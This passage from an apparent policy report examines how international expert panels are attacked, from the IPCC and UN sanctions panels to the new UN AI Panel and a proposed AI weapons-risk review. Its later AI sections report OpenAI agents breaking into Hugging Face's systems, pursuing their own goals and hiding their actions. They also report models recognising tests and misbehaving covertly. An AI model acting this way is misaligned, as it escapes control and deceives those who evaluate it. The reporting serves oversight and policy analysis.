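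The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published the text in *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002), the day after the State Department announced its support for Pachauri. According to BBC News' *Climate scientist ousted* (2002), ExxonMobil replied that none of its employees had written the memo, that the company had only passed it on, and that it had no position on who should chair the IPCC.

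The memo proves that the White House received the request from an oil company, but not that the request was why the administration acted nearly 14 months later. Watson had criticised Bush's climate policy, and *Don't like the message?* (Mail & Guardian, 2002) quotes an unnamed official as saying that "the administration is unhappy with Watson". In *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (Physics Today, 2002), IPCC delegates said the United States wanted better relations with India and wanted to be seen supporting developing countries. Most importantly, they said, it expected the IPCC to have less influence in American politics without an American in charge. The administration and the oil industry both wanted Watson replaced, and the published evidence is not enough to separate their roles.

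The United States did not decide the election alone. Harlan Watson, who led the American delegation and was not related to Watson, the defeated chair, said in CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel* that the United States was "just one of 76 countries" that had backed Pachauri. The defeated chair would have needed at least 14 of those countries to switch sides to win. India had nominated Pachauri in September 2001, and Giles (2002) reported that no other nomination had arrived by the March deadline. Many developing countries wanted one of their own specialists as chair, according to Dickson (2002).

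This understates the American role. When the United States declined to renominate Watson, its own scientist, other countries had to do so late in the race. Dickson adds that the United States rejected a compromise in which Watson and Pachauri would have shared the job, although India did not want that either. The British government had backed Watson, but it told Parliament a few days later that the IPCC would be "in good hands" under Pachauri (Hansard (2002)).

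If the purpose was to get a more compliant IPCC, it failed. When Pachauri took over, he said the world needed to go well beyond the emissions cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, and the IPCC's 2007 report, completed under him, expressed more confidence than its predecessor that people were causing global warming. The first damage to his reputation came from supporters of the IPCC. Two days after the vote, Al Gore, the former US vice-president who later shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC, described him in the *New York Times* as the Bush administration's "let's drag our feet" candidate.

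### Who sits on a sanctions panel

In 2021 Russia delayed the work of four African sanctions panels by holding up appointments to them. Some of the experts had recently accused Russians of serious abuses. In June the panel on the Central African Republic had accused Russian military instructors and the local troops they supported of indiscriminate killings and looting, according to the Associated Press (2021). Russia denied the allegations. In May the panel on Libya had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had sent between 800 and 1,200 fighters there.

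The panels lost working time because new experts could not start without the Council's consent. By the end of September, the previous experts' mandates had been over for three months on South Sudan and two months on the Congo, according to Reuters' *Flouting UN sanctions in Africa?*. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, openly admitted the holds and complained that Westerners dominated the panels.

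ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, reported that Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, thought Russia wanted to divert attention from Wagner. That explanation fits the Central African Republic well but other cases less well. Russia also held up the panels on South Sudan and the Congo, while the Libya panel, which had just published the figures on Wagner, was unaffected because its mandate ran until August 2022. Russia seems to have stopped whichever panels needed its agreement at the time. Some other Council members were also receptive to the complaint about Western dominance. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) describes a sharp divide over sanctions, with Western countries on one side and China, Russia and the Council's African members on the other.

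A state can use the same power to leave a panel with no experts. The UN's sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, along with the mandate for a panel to monitor them. Security Council members never agreed on who should sit on the panel, so it had no members for the year it existed. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of its mandate, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Eleven members voted for the extension. Proposing different experts could not have solved the problem, since Russia and China maintain that the sanctions no longer exist.

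Diplomats, at least, can see when an expert is blocked, but it is much harder to tell whether an expert already on a panel is taking instructions. Kapoor explains in a primer on sanctions panels (Harvard Law School, 2024) that the UN hires the experts as consultants rather than staff to protect their independence. But a consultant on a one-year contract may need a government job to return to.

Some former members have described colleagues who answered to their governments. Katsuhisa Furukawa, a Japanese researcher who served on the North Korea panel from 2011 to 2016, wrote in a book about his time there that Chinese and Russian colleagues resisted findings that embarrassed their governments. In 2011, before Furukawa joined, the Chinese expert refused to sign one of the panel's reports, and diplomats told reporters that Beijing had pressured him.

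These accounts need some caution, because Furukawa came from a country that wanted the sanctions enforced, and a Chinese expert who says the evidence against a Chinese company is thin may be right. The panel's other members could also be suspected of divided loyalty, since American officials reportedly briefed them without their Chinese and Russian colleagues. A better sign of divided loyalty is a pattern, over several years, of an expert demanding more proof only when the subject is their own country.

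A panel whose members have opposing loyalties is not necessarily captured. No member of the North Korea panel could write its report alone. This made the reports slower and sometimes weaker, but it also meant that a finding about a Chinese ship had usually survived an argument with a Chinese expert.

### American eavesdropping through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Commission borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and also depended on governments for intelligence. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and others supplied it freely in the 1990s, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. The Commission could hardly have worked without that intelligence, because Iraq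 was lying to it and until 1995 denied having had a biological weapons programme.

The Iraqi security services that hid weapons documents also guarded the president, Saddam Hussein. What an inspector learned about how these services moved and communicated could help find hidden files, but it could also help an air force or a group planning a coup find Saddam.

From 1996, with the approval of the Commission's leaders, inspectors carried radio scanners to pick up Iraqi security traffic and learn how Iraq prepared for their visits. In 1998 the United States took over the operation with more advanced equipment and began to decide which of the results the Commission would receive. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had helped run the earlier effort, objected. He resigned that August, mainly in protest at what he saw as weak American support for inspections, and began to speak publicly about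 the Commission's ties to intelligence agencies.

American agencies also ran an operation without the Commission's approval. Cameras that the inspectors had installed at Iraqi industrial sites sent pictures to Baghdad through relay towers. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in this system to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. The interceptions had little to do with banned weapons, and according to the newspaper the Commission did not know about them.

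The *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* had already reported, on 6 January 1999, that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence for itself, citing advisers to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, among others. The State Department said it had only helped the Commission do its job and had not used it to undermine the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led the Commission, also denied letting any country spy through it.

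Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years and had obstructed them since 1991, well before the scanners arrived. It expelled the Americans among them in 1997 and cut off most cooperation in 1998. The inspectors left that December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The newspaper reports therefore did not cause Iraq to reject the inspectors, but they made it very hard for anyone to insist that Iraq take them back, because its main accusation had turned out to be partly true.

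The Commission never returned to Iraq. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with a new one, whose inspectors would be UN employees instead of people on loan from governments. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Iraq still kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, and by then nobody had been able to check on site for almost four years whether it was rearming.

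The case that the intelligence agencies also influenced what the Commission reported is far weaker than the case that they misused its equipment. *A Farewell to Arms Control*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, argues that the Commission could have reported by 1996 that Iraq had disarmed, but that American and British officials inside the inspections steered its leaders away from that conclusion. SIPRI's article supports part of this, saying there was general agreement by 1998 that the weapons programmes were dead, with a few questions unanswered. But Iraq's own concealment gave the Commission good reason to keep asking questions.

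### The WHO-China study of the origins of COVID-19

In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the animal source of the virus that causes COVID-19 and find out how the virus had reached people. They did not mention a laboratory accident in the request. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission, so it had to agree the terms of the work with China. Two of its staff negotiated the terms in China that July, and the WHO published them in November.

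Under the terms, Chinese scientists would carry out the first round of studies of subjects such as the earliest patients and the animals sold at the Huanan market in Wuhan. International experts would then review the results with them. The joint team of 17 Chinese and 17 international members wrote the report together, so either side could resist a sentence it disliked. The international members arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after the outbreak began, and spent two of their four weeks there in quarantine.

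The visiting team most wanted data on 174 people who had fallen ill in Wuhan in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they had asked for anonymised records of each patient and had received mostly summaries. With the individual records, the team could have checked when each patient fell ill, whom the patient had met and whether anyone had asked the patient about places other than the market. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said privacy law prevented his colleagues from letting the visitors copy some of the data.

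Chinese researchers had also searched 76,000 medical records from October and November 2019 for earlier cases. They picked out 92 patients with compatible symptoms and tested the blood of 67, all of whom were negative. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers took the blood more than a year after the illnesses, when antibodies could have faded. The international members also thought the search had defined a suspicious case too narrowly.

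The report, published on 30 March 2021, rated transmission of the virus to people through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely". It rated infection through frozen food, an explanation Chinese officials had promoted, "possible", and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The team had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology for a few hours and not audited its records.

On the day the report appeared, Tedros said that the team had told him of difficulties in getting raw data and that its assessment of a laboratory accident was not extensive enough. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained about the delay and the missing data. In July Tedros said there had been a "premature push" to rule out a laboratory accident. He proposed a second round of studies that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused.

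Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international members, gave the clearest account of the bargaining. He told Danish television in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had opposed any mention of a laboratory until two days before the end of the visit. They then accepted it on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of that possibility. He described the words "extremely unlikely" as the team's own choice.

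Other members remembered the visit differently. Peter Daszak, a British zoologist based in the United States, said he had found trust and openness among the Chinese scientists. But his organisation had funded research at the Wuhan institute, which was a conflict of interest whether or not it affected anything he wrote. Critics therefore discounted his judgement and accused the WHO of choosing a member with a stake in the answer.

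More evidence of withheld data emerged in early 2023, when scientists outside China noticed that an international database contained genetic sequences from swabs taken at the Huanan market in January 2020. Some of the swabs that contained the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Tedros said China could and should have shared the data three years earlier. The sequences supported the animal explanation, which suggests that China was not simply hiding evidence of a laboratory accident.

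In June 2025 a new group of WHO advisers concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had still not provided the information they needed. Their view of animal spread was close to the joint study's, but they were much more cautious about ruling out a laboratory accident. China's control over the evidence and its say over the text make the joint study the best-documented case of partial capture among those described here. The study's main conclusion may have been right, but readers could not tell from the report alone.

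### What critics and attackers gain from a true accusation

A panel can often answer a false accusation with evidence others can check, as Russell's team did for the climate scientists by rebuilding their temperature record. It has no such answer when the accusation is true, and its earlier denials start to look like part of the deception. Outsiders also cannot see where the interference stopped, so although most of the inspectors in Iraq were doing the job the Council had given them, none could easily prove it after January 1999.

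A true account of political interference can also be used against an organisation years later. In October 2020, eighteen years after the United States forced Bustani out as head of the OPCW, Russia invited him to speak to the Security Council about Douma, where he had become a critic of the OPCW's investigation. The United States, Britain, France and three other members voted against hearing him, and only three members voted in favour. Russia's ambassador then read his statement aloud. Bustani's dismissal made the claim of American control over the OPCW sound more plausible than Russia could have made it sound on its own, though it is not evidence about how two gas cylinders reached their positions in 2018. The refusal to hear him probably helped Russia too.

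Whether a government gains when its interference is exposed depends on what it wanted from the panel. The United States wanted inspectors in Iraq, so it lost something it valued when its eavesdropping was discovered, and Iraq benefited. A government that would prefer to have no panel risks much less. It gets a softer report or advance warning of what the experts know if its interference stays secret, and exposure makes the public trust the panel less, which also suits it.

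China's position after the joint study was somewhere in between. Its officials could quote the words "extremely unlikely" for months, and much of the anger about the missing data fell on the WHO. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, citing its handling of the pandemic and its failure to show independence from its members' political influence. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The American decision left the WHO short of money, and in May 2025 China promised it an extra $500 million over five years.

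## What attacks have the first international AI panels met?

The UN AI Panel has faced less hostility than the panels on North Korea, Syria or the climate, though its members started work less than a year ago. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing them in February 2026. After the first report came out in July, researchers and journalists criticised the panel for revealing too little about its donors and its members' interests, and much of that criticism is fair. The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate review of research, which was still published.

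### How the UN AI Panel works

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of a government or an employer. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and publish one report a year, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. They may not tell governments what to do or cover military uses of AI.

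The Secretary-General chooses the 40 nominees for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Ressa, a Filipino journalist, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

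The Assembly gave the panel no new money. The UN has to provide a secretariat from its existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The panel met in person in Madrid in April. Bengio told the Assembly in June that more such meetings were vital and asked governments to help pay for them, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

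### A panel without an assembly of governments

At the IPCC, governments set the rules and approve each summary line by line. The UN AI Panel's members make their own rules, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and listen to its views.

When governments negotiated the resolution, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

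As a result, no government can hold up a report because it dislikes a sentence, and no group of countries can stall the timetable as some have at the IPCC. A single member cannot block a report either. Bengio said in June that any member could refuse to endorse the finished text, and that the report would then record the disagreement. No member refused to endorse the first report. At its launch, according to a United Nations transcript, Bengio cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example of what happens when scientific evidence and policy preferences mix.

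The disadvantage is that governments can easily disown a text they never approved. The members also had to invent their procedures within a few months, and outsiders still know little about those procedures.

Governments kept some control over the panel's future. The members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and the Assembly will then have to appoint others for the panel to continue. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the panel. Opponents of the panel would need a majority in the Assembly.

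The next Secretary-General will matter too, because they will presumably draw up the next list of members. António Guterres, who has championed the panel, is stepping down after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues call the choice of his successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026).

### The vote to appoint the members

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The vote took place only because the United States asked for one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate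 or stifle new technologies.

The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes two further objections from the delegate, Lauren Lovelace. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

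The complaint about regulation is wrong about the panel, which cannot even recommend a policy. Lovelace was also objecting to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the same resolution created, where governments discuss policy but cannot make binding rules. The fear of authoritarian influence is more reasonable as a general worry, but the list contained two Chinese experts and one Russian alongside two Americans, and a few members cannot dictate a report that the others reject.

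The complaint about selection has more substance. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN has also published the criteria, which included expertise and a balance of regions and sexes. However, its public account does not explain how the reviewers weighed these criteria against each other to narrow 2,600 applicants to 40. The UN could answer the complaint by publishing that explanation.

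No such step would have answered the rest of the American case, because Lovelace rejected the UN's role in AI governance altogether. The United States had also let the panel's founding resolution pass six months earlier, and the panel's mandate had not changed since. At the meeting where that resolution passed, the United States demanded a vote on a different resolution and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, so it could have opposed the founding resolution in the same way.

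The United States was opposing the panel's existence rather than its work, because the panel had not yet written anything. A government can reasonably think that the UN should stay out of AI, and the United States opposed the panel openly. It lost the vote heavily, although 72 of the General Assembly's 193 members recorded no position.

Ukraine had a much narrower objection. It supported the panel but abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and might therefore have a conflict of interest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists him as managing director of "human-centric AI" at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. He does have links to Russian institutions, then, though he does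 not run the bank.

Anyone can check that objection, and replacing one expert would have met it. But Ukraine did not apply it evenly, since other members also advise governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Ukraine's delegate did not object to him. Russia's war gives Ukraine an obvious reason to single out the Russian member, but the question about Neznamov's independence would be fair whoever asked it.

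Several governments regretted that the United States had forced a vote. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries and China, said those countries needed a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. Mexico praised the balance of the list. Britain voted in favour, but urged the panel's members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. If the panel had done this before its first report, it would have avoided some of the criticism that followed.

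### The July report and its critics

The members wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks and released it on 1 July 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. As evidence, Ressa said at the launch that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test experts designed to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. She also said that the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. Bengio added that no known technique guarantees that an AI system will follow instructions.

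A reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The co-chairs answered that making recommendations was not their job, and Bengio said that doing so would politicise the panel.

Governments had already questioned the co-chairs in June, though no American delegate spoke. The European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies or AI laboratories. Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methods and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. India warned against concentrating only on risks, and Russia insisted on a politically neutral report that kept to civilian uses. China hoped for practical recommendations, which the mandate does not allow.

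None of this was an attack, but it showed how hard it will be to satisfy everyone. Ressa and Bengio answered the questions about conflicts and disagreements but did not say whether they would publish the panel's methods.

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most thorough critique. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that first proposed the panel, so they were hardly enemies of the project. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, made three main complaints about the contents:

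- The report warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do.
- It noted that "no member endorses every point" without showing where the members disagreed.
- It emphasised the most advanced models and catastrophic risks over the harms of existing systems, which matched the interests of some prominent members, and it did not explain this choice.

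The first problem is partly unavoidable. As Ressa pointed out, developers can watch their systems in use, while everyone else sees only what the developers choose to share. But the panel could have marked which findings relied on a company's own account. The second complaint is harder to answer, because Ressa had told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". If no member endorses every point, readers need to know which points lack support. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the panel publish its methods, set out competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. The IPCC already states its confidence in each finding, though its authors have sometimes misused the scale.

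*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, made a harsher version of the complaint about developers. It objected to the panel's account of software flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase its Mythos model. In April 2026 a group called AISLE had reproduced those results with eight openly available models, and the blogger said the panel left this out. The omission matters because Mythos is less exceptional if weaker models can do the same. However, finding a known flaw again is easier than discovering it, so AISLE's work does not settle how capable Mythos is.

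Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the definition of AI in the panel's report. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The panel described them as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning people. Salvaggio argued that this omission hides the responsibility of the companies that build AI, and blamed it on Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers do not expect.

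The comparison of definitions is accurate, but the OECD had dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023. Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which the panel says harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. The omission therefore looks more like careless drafting than a policy of protecting companies, and adding a few words would fix it.

The academic critics and the bloggers both pointed to specific passages that anyone can look up, and they mostly asked for a better report. The panel can respond in its next one, due in May 2027.

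### The brief on OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks with little supervision.) On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about this incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises it.

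The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control agents.

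The brief was a new kind of work for the panel because it made findings about a particular event at a named company. It resembles the OPCW's work in Douma more than an IPCC assessment. But the OPCW could take samples and interview witnesses, and the AI panel's founding resolution gives it no power to demand records from anyone. Outsiders can check that the break-in happened much more easily than they can check why the agents did it, so OpenAI or a sympathetic government would have most room to dispute the brief's explanation.

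The panel also took some risks in how it published. It released an "advance unedited version" of the brief while world leaders were gathering in New York, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The brief suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term the UN normally uses for joint action against threats to peace. A government that wanted to accuse the panel of straying into military matters could quote that phrase. In June, Bengio had told the Assembly that the panel avoided military applications but could discuss cyberattacks by criminals or terrorists.

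### Ties to technology companies and their funders

Four days after the brief appeared, the British news site Byline Times accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline of *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), those companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

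This admission is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. A conflict of interest is a tie that might affect a person's judgement, and the founding resolution requires members to disclose such conflicts because some members were expected to have them. To show that a tie had biased a finding, a critic would need to know which member had it, whether that member worked on the finding, and how the tie changed it.

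The brief was also bad publicity for OpenAI, which one would not expect from a panel that favoured the company. Salvaggio would dispute this, having argued in July that warnings about terrifyingly powerful AI serve as free advertising for its makers. But if praise and alarm both count as favours to the industry, no finding could clear the panel of bias.

Members' employment is easier to establish than donors' influence. Oweke counted four members with primary jobs at big American technology firms. They appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic, so at least two of the four work for companies with a large stake in what the panel says about those developers. The count leaves out members at companies outside the United States, such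 as Neznamov, who works for Sberbank, and Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and is still an executive there.

In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended choosing experts for the main committee who had no direct ties to industry or government. The UN could have avoided most of these attacks by following that advice, which would have excluded Neznamov and the four employees of American firms. But the panel would also have lost some of its best-informed members, since companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to figures Ressa gave in July. The UN chose to admit people with conflicts of interest and require them to disclose those conflicts.

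Ressa defended that choice to the Assembly in June. She said that members update their disclosures continually, that the panel strictly limits who can see its documents and attend its meetings, and that members raise any concerns about undue influence among themselves. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders have to trust that they are followed. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the July report. The report named four funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which has its roots in technology wealth) but not how much each had given or on what conditions.

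The critics added that this was "not evidence of capture". They wanted the panel to publish members' full declarations of interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. They also wanted a committee that could exclude members from work on subjects in which they had an interest. The IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The critics also proposed pooling donations so that no government could pay for a particular piece of work.

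The secretariat raises a similar problem. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI policy. The governments asked for support from a wider group of agencies. But the office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The UN says that the secretariat provides "substantive support" when the panel asks for it but does not direct the scientific work. If the panel explained who had drafted what, as Britain asked, readers could judge whether the secretariat had directed the work.

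On the day the July report appeared, news broke that the ITU was setting up a separate commission on AI, with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff as one of its chairs, according to Common Dreams. The commission is not part of the panel, but the connection makes it easier to portray the UN's work on AI as close to the industry.

The critics therefore have a good case about disclosure, but a much weaker one that companies or donors have shaped the panel's findings. Besides criticising OpenAI, the panel has warned about the concentration of power in a handful of companies and about developers testing the safety of their own systems.

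### The American refusal to back the *International AI Safety Report*

Governments started the *International AI Safety Report* because they wanted a shared summary of the research on AI risks. Britain commissioned it and Bengio leads it. About 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in early February 2026. Some 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the European Union.

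The US Department of Commerce backed the first edition in 2025. American officials commented on drafts of the second but declined to add their country's name. They gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether they objected to anything in the text.

The refusal reduced the report's political value. Other governments can no longer say that both the United States and China accept its account of the risks, and the American government can more easily ignore it. But the experts did not need American approval to publish, and the report came out before the AI summit in Delhi as planned.

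Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the UN AI Panel had relied on the report's synthesis of AI's effects and risks and would cite it. Every UN member, including the United States, received the panel's own report in July.

The United States' refusal to sign was mild compared with the other cases described here. As far as anyone has reported, it did not dispute the evidence, demand changes in return for its support or try to stop others from signing. Without a stated objection, it is impossible to say whether a correction would have satisfied it. The timing suggests a broader motive. The refusal became public less than a month after President Trump ordered the withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other bodies, and about ten days before the vote on the UN panel. The administration was leaving many kinds of international bodies, so it probably was not objecting to the science of AI risk in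 particular.

Bengio chairs both projects, which is a more lasting weakness. The UN panel's agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two share a chair and the panel used the report as a source. Discrediting Bengio would also damage both projects.

Some of the material for such an attempt is already public. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and cited his role as chair of the report. Bengio also joined the board of a British funding programme and leads a project that it funds. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed on its own, but asks who checks the roles in combination. That is a reasonable question, and the British government could answer it by commissioning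 and publishing an independent review of all the roles together.

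## How could an AI weapons-risk review panel be attacked, and what would protect it?

An AI weapons-risk review panel would face the same attacks as earlier panels, and its findings would be easier to discredit because outsiders could check little of the evidence. Critics could point to the size of a trial, the age of the model tested or the secrecy of the records. Secure funding and majority votes would help the panel keep working, and published dissents and preserved test records would help people trust its findings. All of these protections have drawbacks, and none can force a government to hand over an assessment it wants to keep secret.

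### Why a reassuring result proves little

A trial can find no uplift because the AI model gave none, or because the trial was too small to detect any. If each group has 100 novices, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 26% could easily be due to chance. Testers would need roughly 770 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gain that big.

Even the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), did not settle whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Its 153 participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks related to making viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more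 than doubling it.

Two governments could quote this trial accurately and reach opposite conclusions. One could say that AI did not help novices finish the work. The other could say that the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. It could add that among people who attended nearly every session, about 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with about 63% of the other group.

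Tests on a computer have found much more uplift than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology problems as novices with only the internet. The gap between the computer and laboratory results may be because solving problems on a screen does not require steady hands or laboratory experience. The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so a trial can also underestimate the danger because its participants are bad at using AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

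Testers also have to decide what to compare a model with. Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The company wanted to know how much risk Beam's release would add (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). That question is reasonable for one company, but if testers compare every new model with the last one, each can show little added risk while the total keeps growing. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small, covered one virus and did not check in a laboratory whether the plans would work.

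Critics could dispute a panel's conclusions even if its measurements were perfect, because researchers have not agreed on how much uplift is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One criterion is to consider only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. A government could prefer another number in good faith, or choose one to protect a company.

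### Models that change, and models that notice tests

A finding applies to one version of a model, and developers may replace that version within months. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. A review panel would then need further time to examine such a study. An earlier experiment by RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI, but it tested models from summer 2023.

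Critics can attack a panel's finding on the grounds that the model it assessed has since been updated. A developer can answer an alarming finding by saying the latest version has better safeguards, and a rival government can answer a reassuring one by saying the latest version is more capable. Either reply may be true. Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing AI risks.

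Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use. If given one record of each kind, the models would have picked out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

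A model may notice a test without changing what it does, so this does not prove that models hide dangerous abilities during tests. But there is some evidence that noticing a test can affect behavior. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it misbehaved covertly more often. The experiment concerned honesty rather than weapons, but it gives critics a reason to doubt any reassuring result.

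Measurements of whether a model recognises a test are open to dispute. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model used to produce the records of real use accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and could change which model seemed best at spotting tests. If a panel reported only that "the model recognised the test", it would invite an argument about how the panel knew.

### Secret evidence and experts with industry ties

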